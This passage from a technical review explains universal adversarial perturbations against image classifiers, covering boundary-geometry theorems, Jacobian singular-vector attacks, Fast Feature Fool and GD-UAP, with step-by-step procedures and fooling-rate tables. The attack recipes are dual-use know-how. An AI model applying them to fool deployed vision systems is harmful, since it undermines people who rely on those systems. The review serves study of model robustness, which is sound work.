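The formula also squares each product, so it counts a normal and its exact opposite as the same direction, even though a step that crosses one boundary moves away from the other. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along any normal in that subspace. This is usually enough to cross a boundary 50 away, but half of the time the component points the wrong way. If every boundary were flat and every normal lay in the subspace, such a vector would fool about 40% of images, close to the measured 38%. In a real network, an image that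 moves away from one boundary can still cross another. A full explanation must account for how one vector can point the right way for so many images.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, tested how far a single shared direction can go. They computed ordinary attacks on 64 images, stacked the attack directions in a matrix, and used only its first singular vector $v$. Their theorem depends on $\lambda$, the average squared alignment of the attack directions with $v$, which is 1 if they are all parallel. If $\epsilon$ is the length of the longest single-image attack, then for any $t$ between 0 and $\sqrt{\lambda}$ the perturbation $\pm(\epsilon/t)\,v$ loses at most

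$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-t^2}$$

of the single-image attack's fooling rate. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $t = 0.5$, for instance, a vector twice as long as the longest attack loses at most 13 percentage points. The proof lets the sign differ from image to image, and the guarantee is worth little unless $\lambda$ is close to 1.

In practice, the singular vector of the DeepFool directions from 64 images fooled VGG-16 on only 12% of images at the usual ℓ2 budget, 4% of the average image norm, and on 37% at 14.2% of the norm. The DeepFool-based algorithm did no better with the same 64 images, but with 10,000 it reached 90.3% at the 4% budget. Kamath and colleagues found no improvement when they computed the singular vector from 1,024 images instead of 64, so the direction itself limited the result, not the sample size.

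### The flat model

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) turned the geometric idea into two theorems, one for flat boundaries and one for curved ones. Both use the distance from an image to its boundary as the unit of length, so $\|r(x)\|_2 = 1$ for every image.

The flat model treats the boundary near each image as a wall at right angles to $r(x)$. The theorem has two conditions:

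- The normals lie almost entirely in one subspace $S$ of dimension $m$. In symbols, $\|P_S\, r(x)\|_2 \ge 1-\eta$ for almost all images, where $P_S$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $S$.
- The flat description holds out to a distance $\rho = \dfrac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta(1-\eta)}$ from each image, with $e \approx 2.718$.

It follows that, for some vector $v$ no longer than $\rho$, either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. The proof draws $v$ at random from the vectors of length $\rho$ in $S$. For each image, the probability that $v$ or $-v$ reaches far enough along $r(x)$ to change the label is at least $1-\delta$. The average share of images whose label changes is therefore also at least $1-\delta$, so at least one vector must achieve that share.

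The phrase "either $v$ or $-v$" reflects the sign problem again. A linear classifier with two labels has a single flat boundary, and a vector that pushes every image of one class across it pushes the other class further away. If the classes are balanced, one vector therefore fools only half the images, although all of them can be fooled by moving each one forward or backward along the same direction. *Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) presents an attack that fixes only the direction and chooses the size of the step for each image, so the perturbation is no longer one fixed pattern.

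The theorem's bound is also loose. With $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0$, the bound is 82 boundary distances, about twice the length that the DeepFool-based pattern needs on CaffeNet. The normals of a linear classifier with 1,000 labels span up to 999 dimensions, which raises the bound to about 260. According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the normals of deep networks typically span even more dimensions than there are labels. The bound for an ImageNet network is then not far below the roughly 390 boundary distances that random noise requires. They concluded that the flat model accounts for linear classifiers but only partly for deep networks.

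### The curved model

A boundary is positively curved where it bends around an image. Someone walking parallel to a straight wall never reaches it, but if the wall bends around them, walking in a straight line soon takes them into it, whether they go left or right. Similarly, if a boundary bends around many images along the same direction, one vector can carry all of them across, and so can its opposite.

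To state this exactly, let $F$ be the rival label's logit minus the current label's, so that $F$ is zero on the boundary. Let $H$ be the Hessian of $F$, its matrix of second derivatives, at the boundary point $x + r$, and let $\alpha = \|\nabla F\|_2/\|r\|_2$. In the curved model, the label changes whenever

$$(v-r)^{T} H\,(v-r) + \alpha\, r^{T}(v-r) \ge 0.$$

(The 2017 text prints "≤" here, but its proof uses "≥", which is the consistent sign.) The first term bends the boundary, which would otherwise be flat.

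The theorem requires a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ in which most directions are positively curved. For a random unit vector $v$ in $S$, take the plane that contains $v$ and $r(x)$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the curvature in that plane must be at least some $\kappa > 0$, meaning that $\alpha^{-1}u^{T}Hu \ge \kappa\|u\|_2^2$ for every $u$ in the plane. This has to hold for almost all images, and the curved description has to be valid out to the distance

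$$\rho = \kappa^{-1/2} + \kappa^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Then a single vector no longer than $\rho$ fools at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images, with no "either $v$ or $-v$".

The first term of $\rho$ is roughly the distance to the boundary when moving at right angles to the normal. The second is the extra distance needed for vectors that lean away from the boundary. It shrinks as $m$ grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace leans less towards or away from any one normal. In the flat theorem, a larger subspace made the bound worse. With illustrative values of $\kappa = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $m = 100$, the curved bound is about 31 boundary distances, compared with 82 for the flat one. The curved theorem also allows the normals to point in any direction.

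Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether real networks have such a subspace, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point. They averaged the Hessians at these points and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was also positively curved on average within this subspace, as long as they kept only a few directions.

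The theorem also gives a way to construct universal perturbations, since any random vector from the subspace should work. The researchers drew such vectors and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools the network on most images. The vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The DeepFool-based algorithm reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network on fewer images, which is good evidence that curvature contributes to this network's vulnerability.

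The evidence for ImageNet is more limited. Plotted slices through CaffeNet's boundary showed strong positive curvature along the DeepFool-based pattern, even though the algorithm does not search for curvature. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions. A direction computed from CaffeNet also had positive curvature in most of the slices shown for VGG-16, which would help explain why patterns transfer between networks. But the slices cover only a few examples, and the paper reports no equivalent of the 85% test for ImageNet.

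A subspace full of patterns that fool the network would also explain why universal perturbations are so diverse and why retraining VGG-F on ten of them helped so little. Two random draws from LeNet's subspace had a normalised inner product below 0.1.

According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, how easily a classifier can be fooled on an image depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Curvature therefore does not cause weakness in general. In neural networks, however, the strongly curved directions happen to be the vulnerable ones too, and most of a universal perturbation lies within the curved directions that images share.

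### The directions a network classifies by

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, proposed that these directions exist because the network uses them to recognise things. They repeated the curvature analysis for each class, looking at the boundary between that class and all the others. Moving an image along a positively curved direction pushed it into the class, moving it along a negatively curved one pushed it out, and moving it along a flat one had almost no effect.

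One direction for "frog" in a CIFAR-10 network looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. When the researchers added it to a picture of a deer, the network classified the picture as "frog", and adding it to other images had much the same effect. Subtracting the stripes also produced "frog", as the curved model predicts. The researchers suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a contrast, because a bird against a blue sky is a bird whether it is black or white.

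This would account for dominant labels. If each direction belongs to a class, a pattern along it sends most images to that class.

Jetley and colleagues tested whether the network relies on these directions by removing everything else from the images. Keeping only the most curved directions for each class preserved much of the accuracy in many cases, on both training and test images. Keeping the same number of flat directions preserved far less. The perturbations produced by DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method had most of their length in the directions useful for classification, as did universal perturbations. When they confined DeepFool to the less useful directions, it needed much larger changes to fool the network.

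Discarding the vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy. On AlexNet, Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet test images from 227 pixels a side to 100 and enlarged them again. DeepFool's fooling rate fell from 100% to 41.7%, while accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Much of the protection disappeared when they made the perturbations ten times longer, which raised the fooling rate to 88.3%. Even then, the perturbations were under 2% of the average image norm.

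They conclude that a network of this kind can't gain robustness by suppressing these directions without losing accuracy. The experiments support this for a network whose weights stay fixed. Retraining can improve the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, as universal adversarial training did for AlexNet.

The geometric explanation should not be taken too literally, for two reasons. First, the boundary of a network like AlexNet consists of many flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Jetley and colleagues, like earlier researchers, estimated curvature from differences between nearby gradients, which measures how the boundary bends overall. Second, if directions stand for classes, the explanation is no longer purely geometric. It comes close to the rival view that the pattern carries features of its own. Zhang and colleagues present both views in their survey.

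### Patterns from a layer's Jacobian

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, also looked for directions that many images share, but inside the network. They chose a hidden layer and asked which small pattern would change its activations most. If $f_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$, then for a small pattern $v$

$$f_i(x+v) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,v,$$

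where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel value. For a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_b$, they solved

$$\max_v \; \sum_{j=1}^{b} \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p = L.$$

The solution is called a $(p,q)$-singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. With $p = q = 2$, it is the ordinary first singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets used $p = \infty$, to match the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, and mostly $q = 10$.

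For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The method avoids storing it by computing only its products with vectors, which standard deep-learning software can do. Each round has four steps:

1. Multiply the current pattern by the Jacobians to get the change in each activation.
2. Raise each change to the power $q-1$, keeping its sign, so that large changes count most.
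3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobians to carry the result back to the pixels.
4. Keep only the sign of each pixel value.

The pattern stabilizes after a few dozen rounds, and multiplying it by 10 makes nearly every entry +10 or −10. The method needs neither labels nor the network's final predictions.

The best patterns computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With $q = 5$, the rate on VGG-19 rose to about 63%, and even 16 images gave 56%. The researchers estimated that a run with 32 images took about a minute. Their run of the DeepFool-based algorithm with 128 images took ten minutes and reached a fooling rate of roughly 20%.

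The fooling rate depends heavily on the choice of layer. On VGG-19, the output of the second pooling step gave 60%, while the next layer gave 33%. The researchers compared layers by their fooling rates on the validation images, so 60% is the best of several attempts. The singular value, which measures how strongly the pattern disturbs the layer, was a poor predictor of the best layer. One VGG-19 layer had a singular value four times that of the pooling layer but a fooling rate of only 52%.

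With enough photographs, the DeepFool-based algorithm is stronger than the singular-vector method, reaching a fooling rate of 77.8% on VGG-19, but the singular-vector method gets most of its effect from very few images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the singular-vector method by limiting how many entries the pattern may change. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a related idea to networks that recover messages from noisy signals, using principal component analysis to compute a universal direction.

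The layers nearest the input tended to give the best patterns, and the strongest pattern looked like a dense mesh of edges. This pattern was computed on VGG-19, but it fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the patterns computed on those two networks did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all such networks learn to detect edges in their first layers, and that adding false edges therefore disrupts any of them. If so, part of the shared weakness arises long before the network compares classes.

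## Fast Feature Fool, the first method without training images (2017)

The singular-vector method uses a few dozen photographs to find a pattern that disturbs a network's inner layers. In *Fast Feature Fool*, a September 2017 conference paper, Mopuri, Garg and Babu also targeted the inner layers but used no photographs. They fed only the pattern to the network and adjusted the pattern's pixels until every convolutional layer responded as strongly as possible. This takes a minute or two per network. The resulting patterns fool shallow networks on about 80% of images and deeper ones on roughly half.

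### From flipping labels to exciting layers

Without training images, Mopuri, Garg and Babu could not optimize a perturbation to change the network's predicted labels, so they needed an objective that depends only on the perturbation and the network.

Fast Feature Fool is based on the idea that a pattern that activates many filters at once adds false responses to those from the photograph. The next layer receives this mixture and responds wrongly too. If the errors build up from layer to layer, the last layers can no longer identify what is in the photograph, and the label changes. The pattern's values must stay between −10 and 10, a span of less than 8% of a photograph's range of pixel values.

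This gives the loss

$$\text{Loss}(v) = -\log\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar{l}_i(v)\Big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \bar{l}_i(v), \qquad \|v\|_\infty \le \xi.$$

Here $\bar{l}_i(v)$ is the mean activation of layer $i$, after negative values are set to zero, when the pattern $v$ is the network's only input. The product covers $K$ layers, which are the five convolutional layers in CaffeNet and the thirteen in VGG-16. For GoogLeNet, the researchers used the output of each Inception module and the convolutional layers outside the modules. They left out the fully connected layers, which they regard as a classifier of the features extracted by earlier layers. In their trials, the convolutional layers were enough.

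### Why a product and not a sum

Suppose a network has two layers. One pattern produces mean activations of 10 and 0.1, and another produces 3 and 3. The first pattern has the larger sum, 10.1 against 6, but barely excites one of the layers. The second pattern has the larger product, 9 against 1, so maximising the product favours patterns that excite all the layers.

The gradient shows the same thing:

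$$\nabla\,\text{Loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\nabla \bar{l}_i(v)}{\bar{l}_i(v)}.$$

Each layer's contribution to the gradient is divided by its current activation, so weak layers count for more. Raising a layer's activation from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while raising it from 10 to 10.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01. Differences in the layers' natural activation scales don't matter, because a constant factor inside the logarithm doesn't change the gradient.

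The logarithm also turns very small products into manageable numbers. If thirteen layers each had a mean activation of 0.01, their product would be $10^{-26}$. Mopuri, Garg and Babu report that the product gave stronger patterns than the sum, but they give no figures for the comparison.

### The procedure

The algorithm keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the pattern:

1. Start with random noise, every value drawn evenly from −10 to 10.
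2. Feed the pattern to the network, then compute the loss and its gradient with respect to each pixel value.
3. Update the pattern with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each value to the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate is 0.1.
4. Clip every value to the range from −10 to 10.
5. After every 300 steps, shrink the whole pattern to the range from −5 to 5 and carry on.
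6. Stop when the loss levels off or when the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images reaches its maximum. Save the pattern that does best on those images.

Step 5 halves the pattern because the loss has no minimum. Larger pixel values generally produce larger activations, so the values soon pile up at the limits. With this learning rate, Adam moves a value by roughly 0.1 per step, so a value that keeps moving outwards gets from 5 to the limit of 10 in about 50 steps. After that, clipping cancels any further change in the same direction. Halving preserves the pattern's shape and gives the values room to move again. Of the intervals the researchers tried, 300 steps worked best. In their 2018 follow-up, Mopuri and colleagues called this fixed schedule "blind" and replaced it with one that rescales only when the pattern has stopped changing much.

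### Fooling rates

The table compares white-box fooling rates, in per cent, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a budget of 10. The rates for noise come from Mopuri and colleagues, and those for the DeepFool-based algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | DeepFool-based, 10,000 images | Gap between the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
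| VGG-F | 12.6 | 81.59 | 93.7 | 12 |
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.92 | 93.3 | 12 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 56.44 | 78.9 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 47.10 | 78.3 | 31 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 43.62 | 77.8 | 34 |

All five patterns do far better than noise, so the basic idea works, but on the deeper networks the method falls well short of the older algorithm. On VGG-19 it also falls short of attacks that use very few photographs, such as the singular-vector method, which reached 56% with 16 images. The result on GoogLeNet compares better, since the DeepFool-based algorithm fooled only a little over 30% of images when it had 500 photographs.

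*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists a rate of 29.78% for ResNet-152, which the 2017 experiments did not include. This is probably a copying error, because Mopuri and colleagues reported exactly that rate for their own later method. It contributes to the average gap of 31 points in the 2021 table, compared with 22 points over the five networks in the table above.

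### Transfer

A pattern computed on one network with Fast Feature Fool fools the other four on 41.3% of images on average. DeepFool-based patterns average 53.6% over the same pairs of networks, so their lead is about half as large in transfer as in white-box tests. For patterns computed on GoogLeNet, Fast Feature Fool does slightly better, at 44% against 42%. Its true lead on these patterns may be larger, because two later groups could not reproduce the original transfer rate of the DeepFool-based pattern from GoogLeNet to VGG-16.

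The white-box fooling rates on the deep networks look less impressive beside these transfer rates. VGG-19's own perturbation fools it on 43.6% of images, and perturbations from the other networks fool it on 38% to 42%. Access to VGG-19's weights therefore raises the fooling rate by only a few points. The method seems to disrupt convolutional networks in general and to make little use of VGG-19's particular features. On VGG-F and CaffeNet, however, the network's own perturbation has a fooling rate at least 25 points higher than the best one from another network.

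Mopuri, Garg and Babu also tried starting the optimisation for three deeper networks from the finished VGG-F pattern instead of random noise. Fooling rates rose by between 2.2 and 2.5 points, to 58.9% on GoogLeNet, 49.5% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on VGG-19, so starting from noise had evidently not produced the best patterns possible with this loss.

### Run time

Mopuri, Garg and Babu timed both methods on the same graphics card, an Nvidia Titan X, and gave the DeepFool-based algorithm 10,000 images:

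| Network | Fast Feature Fool | DeepFool-based | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 69 s | 3,507 s | 50 |
| CaffeNet | 54 s | 3,947 s | 73 |
| GoogLeNet | 128 s | 13,781 s | 108 |

Each step of Fast Feature Fool needs only one gradient for one input, while the older algorithm runs DeepFool on thousands of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe the choice between them as a trade-off between effectiveness and speed.

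That trade turned out to be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues optimised a pattern on mini-batches of ImageNet photographs for 1,000 steps, which took about one minute on a single, newer graphics card. The pattern fooled VGG-16 on 97.4% of images. An attacker who has photographs can therefore use them to make a pattern quickly without DeepFool. The lasting advantage of the 2017 method is that it works for attackers who have no photographs.

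### The DeepFool-based algorithm on the wrong photographs

An attacker without ImageNet could still run the DeepFool-based algorithm on other photographs. Mopuri, Garg and Babu tested this with Places-205, a dataset of scenes sorted into 205 categories. They ran the algorithm on 10,000 Places-205 photographs to attack CaffeNet and GoogLeNet networks trained on ImageNet, then measured the fooling rate on ImageNet's validation images.

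They also did the reverse. Networks of the same two designs, trained on Places-205, were the targets, ImageNet supplied the photographs for the attack, and the test images came from the validation set of Places-205. Fast Feature Fool used only the target network in each case. The rates are in per cent:

| Target network | DeepFool-based, matching dataset | DeepFool-based, other dataset | Fast Feature Fool |
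|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet trained on ImageNet | 93.3 | 73.09 | 80.92 |
| GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet | 78.9 | 28.17 | 56.44 |
| CaffeNet trained on Places-205 | – | 77.21 | 87.61 |
| GoogLeNet trained on Places-205 | – | 52.53 | 78.08 |

When the older algorithm used photographs from Places-205 instead of ImageNet, its fooling rate fell by 20 percentage points on CaffeNet and 51 on GoogLeNet. On GoogLeNet, 10,000 Places-205 photographs worked no better than 500 from ImageNet. Fast Feature Fool did better in all four tests with mismatched datasets. The older algorithm's loss on Places-205 networks with ImageNet photographs is unknown, because the researchers did not also run it on those networks with Places-205 photographs.

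Mopuri and colleagues later ran the DeepFool-based algorithm on random noise with roughly the brightness range of photographs. The resulting pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 10.56% of images, about as many as a random pattern did. With no input images, the algorithm did not converge. Photographs from the wrong dataset therefore work better than noise, but much worse than photographs from the right one.

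The researchers concluded that methods which push images across decision boundaries need photographs from the target's training distribution. The experiment supports this for the DeepFool-based algorithm, with one figure per case and no repeated runs. It doesn't establish the same for every method that tries to change labels, and in 2020 a different method succeeded with unrelated photographs. DeepFool follows the boundaries nearest to the images it receives, and the boundaries near a photograph of a kitchen may differ from those near a photograph of a terrier. That could explain the result, but neither paper tested it.

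### Moving a finished pattern to another dataset

Mopuri, Garg and Babu call their patterns "triply universal", because one pattern works across images, across network designs and across training datasets. For the last of these, they took patterns computed on ImageNet networks and added them to images for networks of the same design trained on Places-205. Their table gives only the absolute change in the fooling rate, in percentage points:

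| Pattern | CaffeNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-based | 30.05 | 18.89 | 24.50 |
| Fast Feature Fool | 18.59 | 3.96 | 6.10 |

The Fast Feature Fool paper calls its method's transfer performance "far better" on this evidence. But an attack that starts with a lower fooling rate has less of it to lose, and an attacker cares about the rate that remains. On CaffeNet, subtracting the losses from the ImageNet rates leaves about 63% for the DeepFool-based pattern and 62% for Fast Feature Fool, so the two are nearly equal. On VGG-16, the DeepFool-based pattern still fools about 59% of images, while Fast Feature Fool fools 43% if its rate fell and 51% if it rose. The table doesn't give the direction of the change, which also determines which method fools more images on GoogLeNet. The new patterns are more stable across datasets, but the figures don't show that they fool more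 images after the dataset changes.

### The 1,000 held-out images

Fast Feature Fool computes its gradient without photographs, but Mopuri, Garg and Babu chose which pattern to save by checking the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images. They nonetheless state that the method needs only the target network. They do not name the source of the images; the 2018 follow-up used PASCAL VOC.

The 1,000 images are used only to choose among a series of candidate patterns, so they can do little to shape the pattern's 150,528 values, but they are enough to avoid a bad choice. For a true fooling rate near 50%, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish patterns whose rates differ by five points or more. This check is useful because the loss does not measure fooling, so the pattern with the lowest loss may not fool the most images. Nobody has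 reported how much worse the 2017 patterns would be without the check, so the claim that the method needs no data is true of the optimisation but unproven for the procedure as a whole.

### From strong activations to wrong labels

The loss contains no label, logit or photograph, so a pattern that strongly activates the layers may not change the network's prediction. In a first-layer filter, for example, the responses to the photograph and to the pattern add up, and the activation function then sets negative totals to zero. Suppose the pattern alone produces a response of 8, which improves the loss. If the photograph produces −50 at the same position, the total is −42, which becomes zero, and the pattern has no effect. If the photograph produces 50, the total is 58, a change of 16%. A pattern with a response of −8 would disturb the filter just as much in that case, by lowering 50 to 42, but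 it would not improve the loss because its activation on its own is zero.

Mopuri and colleagues examined the connection on VGG-16 with a slightly different version of the loss. They compared how strongly the last convolutional layer responded to the pattern alone with how much the pattern changed that layer's response to photographs. The two quantities differed but were strongly correlated over the course of the optimisation. The disturbance also grew with depth, as expected from the original reasoning. At the input to the final layer, the average change was 87% as large as the undisturbed signal, yet the pattern left the label unchanged on more than half of the images. The correlation comes from successive stages of a single optimisation, so it is limited evidence that stronger activations lead to more wrong labels in general.

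Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, object that the loss counts only positive activations and weights all layers equally. Their own method excludes the deepest 70% of ResNet-152's convolutional layers and the deepest 40% of GoogLeNet's from the positive part of its loss, but none of AlexNet's. For the deep networks, exciting only some of the layers gave higher fooling rates than exciting all of them. They argue that early layers detect features that many networks share, while later ones are more specialised.

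The input matters at least as much as the choice of layers. Mopuri and colleagues raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 47.1% to 72.7% by applying the 2017 loss to training photographs with the pattern added and using their improved rescaling. Lee and colleagues' 2025 method also maximises activations, but it feeds the network enlarged crops of noise that already contain the pattern, rather than the pattern alone. They report fooling rates of 96.26% on VGG-16 and 85.65% on ResNet-152. Maximising activations can therefore work on deep networks too, and much of the weakness of the 2017 patterns probably came from optimising them without photographs or noise in the background.

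## The generalised data-free objective and the use of simple image statistics (2018)

Fast Feature Fool optimises a pattern with no image behind it, although the pattern is later added to photographs. In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues published a revised method, GD-UAP, named after its "generalizable data-free" objective. They changed the loss and the rule for shrinking the pattern, and added the option of placing noise or photographs behind the pattern during optimisation. The background made the most difference. On VGG-19, the other two changes alone gave a fooling rate of 41%, slightly below Fast Feature Fool's, and adding noise raised it to 65%.

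### A new loss and a new rescaling rule

Fast Feature Fool maximises the mean activation of each convolutional layer. GD-UAP maximises the ℓ2 norm of the layer's activations instead:

$$\text{Loss}(v) = -\log\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|l_i(v)\|_2\Big), \qquad \|v\|_\infty \le \xi.$$

Here $l_i(v)$ is the list of all activations in layer $i$. The norm squares each activation, so it is larger for a few large activations than for many small ones with the same mean. For example, four activations of 1 have the same mean as one activation of 4 and three zeros, but the norms are 2 and 4. For an active unit with activation $a$, the derivative of the log-mean is the same whatever the size of $a$, whereas the derivative of the log-norm is $a/\|l_i\|_2^2$, so GD-UAP pushes hardest on the units that already respond most.

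To isolate this change, the researchers tested both losses with the new rescaling rule and training photographs as the background. The ℓ2 norm raised the fooling rate from 88.35% to 91.54% on CaffeNet, from 72.68% to 77.77% on VGG-16 and from 65.43% to 66.68% on ResNet-152. They don't report the same comparison without photographs.

The new rescaling rule replaces the fixed schedule of one halving every 300 steps. After each step, the algorithm computes the share of pixel values that have reached the limit of 10 or −10. If that share has grown by less than 0.00001, the algorithm halves every value in the pattern. For a 224-by-224 image this threshold is about 1.5 values, so the algorithm waits until almost no more values are reaching the limit. Late in a run, the values may need more than 300 steps to return to the limit after a halving, and the old schedule would have halved them again too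 early. Lee and colleagues still used the rule, with the same threshold, in 2025.

Without a background, the two changes together achieved little. Compared with Fast Feature Fool, fooling rates rose by 4.0 points on CaffeNet, 4.4 on VGG-F and 2.2 on GoogLeNet, but fell by 1.6 on VGG-16 and 2.9 on VGG-19.

### Noise as a stand-in for photographs

When the pattern is the only input, the network receives values between −10 and 10. In use, the pattern is a small addition to a photograph with values from 0 to 255. The photograph then largely determines which units are active, so a pattern that excites a filter on its own may have no effect on that filter when added to a photograph.

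Mopuri and colleagues dealt with this by adding the pattern to pseudo-images made of Gaussian noise. The noise has the same mean as the training images and a spread that puts 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. For a mean in the middle of that range, the standard deviation would be about 39. The loss becomes

$$\text{Loss}(v) = -\sum_{d\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)}\log\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|l_i(d+v)\|_2\Big),$$

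where $d$ is a pseudo-image. The researchers call this the range prior, a prior being knowledge that one supplies in advance. In practice they generated one noise image twice the size of the network's input and took random crops from it, some of them blurred or rotated.

The noise has roughly the right brightness but no objects or outlines. It pushes the optimiser towards patterns that still raise activations when a much stronger signal is present. It is unclear whether the rotations helped, since GD-UAP's average fooling rate fell when Lee and colleagues applied rotation, scaling and block shuffling directly to noise.

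The background can also consist of real training photographs, in which case $d$ becomes $x$. Even then, the loss only raises activations and uses neither true labels nor the network's predictions.

### Results on six networks

The table gives white-box fooling rates, in per cent, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a budget of 10. The last column repeats the original results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

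| Network | GD-UAP, no prior | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, training photographs | DeepFool-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 84.88 | 87.02 | 91.54 | 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 85.96 | 91.81 | 92.64 | 93.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 45.47 | 63.08 | 77.77 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 40.68 | 64.67 | 75.51 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.78 | 37.3 | 66.68 | 84.0 |

Noise raised the fooling rate by 12 points on average, and photographs raised it by another 12, so about half of the benefit of real photographs came from getting the size of the input right. The proportion varies between networks. On VGG-F, noise accounted for 5.9 of the 6.7 points that photographs added, but on ResNet-152 it accounted for only 7.5 of 36.9.

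The range-prior pattern made for ResNet-152 fooled that network on 37.3% of images, fewer than the patterns made for CaffeNet (38.6%) and VGG-F (40.7%). An attacker with ResNet-152's weights would therefore have done better using either of these much smaller networks. This fits the objection by Liu and colleagues that exciting every layer is a poor strategy for very deep networks, although the same loss reached 66.68% on ResNet-152 when photographs were used. Later papers report quite different fooling rates for GD-UAP. Lee and colleagues, for example, list 90.01% on VGG-16.

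Transfer also improved. Averaged over the five networks in the 2017 experiments, range-prior patterns fooled networks other than the one they were made for on 50% of images, compared with 41% for Fast Feature Fool and 54% for the DeepFool-based algorithm. The exception was GoogLeNet's pattern, whose fooling rate rose by 15 points on GoogLeNet itself but fell from 44% to 42% on the other networks.

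### The DeepFool-based algorithm on the same kind of noise

The DeepFool-based algorithm did not benefit from this kind of noise, which suggests that GD-UAP's gain depends at least partly on the activation loss. When Mopuri and colleagues ran the DeepFool-based algorithm on the noise, its pattern fooled GoogLeNet on only 10.56% of real images, about the rate for a random pattern, whereas GD-UAP reached 71.44% with the range prior. They report only the rate on real images, so the DeepFool-based pattern may still have fooled the network on the noise itself.

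The test used one network and one boundary-crossing method, so it does not show that noise is useless for every attack outside the activation family. Lee and colleagues list 82.60% on GoogLeNet for AT-UAP-U, a 2022 method that applies adversarial attacks to random noise. The failure seems specific to the DeepFool-based algorithm.

### Measuring fooling without labels to flip

Nothing in the activation loss refers to classes, so it can attack networks that do other things. The usual fooling rate doesn't apply to them, because it counts images whose single label changes. Mopuri and colleagues proposed a generalised fooling rate. Take any score $M$ that normally compares a prediction with the truth and has a maximum of $R$. Use it to compare the network's output on the perturbed image, $\hat{y}_v$, with its output on the clean image, $\hat{y}$:

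$$\mathrm{GFR}(M) = \frac{R - M(\hat{y}_v, \hat{y})}{R}.$$

If $M$ is ordinary accuracy, $M(\hat{y}_v, \hat{y})$ is the share of images that keep their predicted label, and the formula reduces to the usual fooling rate. Like that rate, it can be computed without ground truth. $M$ must have a fixed maximum, so it can't be an average error in metres, which has no upper limit.

#### Segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel, and its output is usually scored by mean intersection over union (IoU). Here the score compares the network's maps for the clean and perturbed images. The IoU for a category is the number of pixels assigned to it in both maps divided by the number assigned to it in at least one, and the mean is taken over all categories. If the clean map has 100 "cat" pixels, the perturbed map has 60, and 40 pixels are "cat" in both, the union is 120 and the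 IoU for "cat" is 1/3. If "cat" were the only category scored, the generalised fooling rate would be 1 − 1/3, or about 67%.

The researchers attacked four networks trained on PASCAL VOC, with 20 kinds of object plus "background", and tested on 736 images. Background makes up 65.4% of the pixels in the 2012 training set, so they also tried a selection of 2,833 photographs in which it covers less than half of each image. These are generalised fooling rates for mean IoU, in per cent:

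| Pattern | FCN-Alex | FCN-8s-VGG | DL-VGG | DL-RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 80.2 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 86.6 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 35.6 |
| GD-UAP, all training photographs | 86.0 | 61.2 | 44.8 | 58.6 |
| GD-UAP, photographs with less background | 89.6 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 56.6 |

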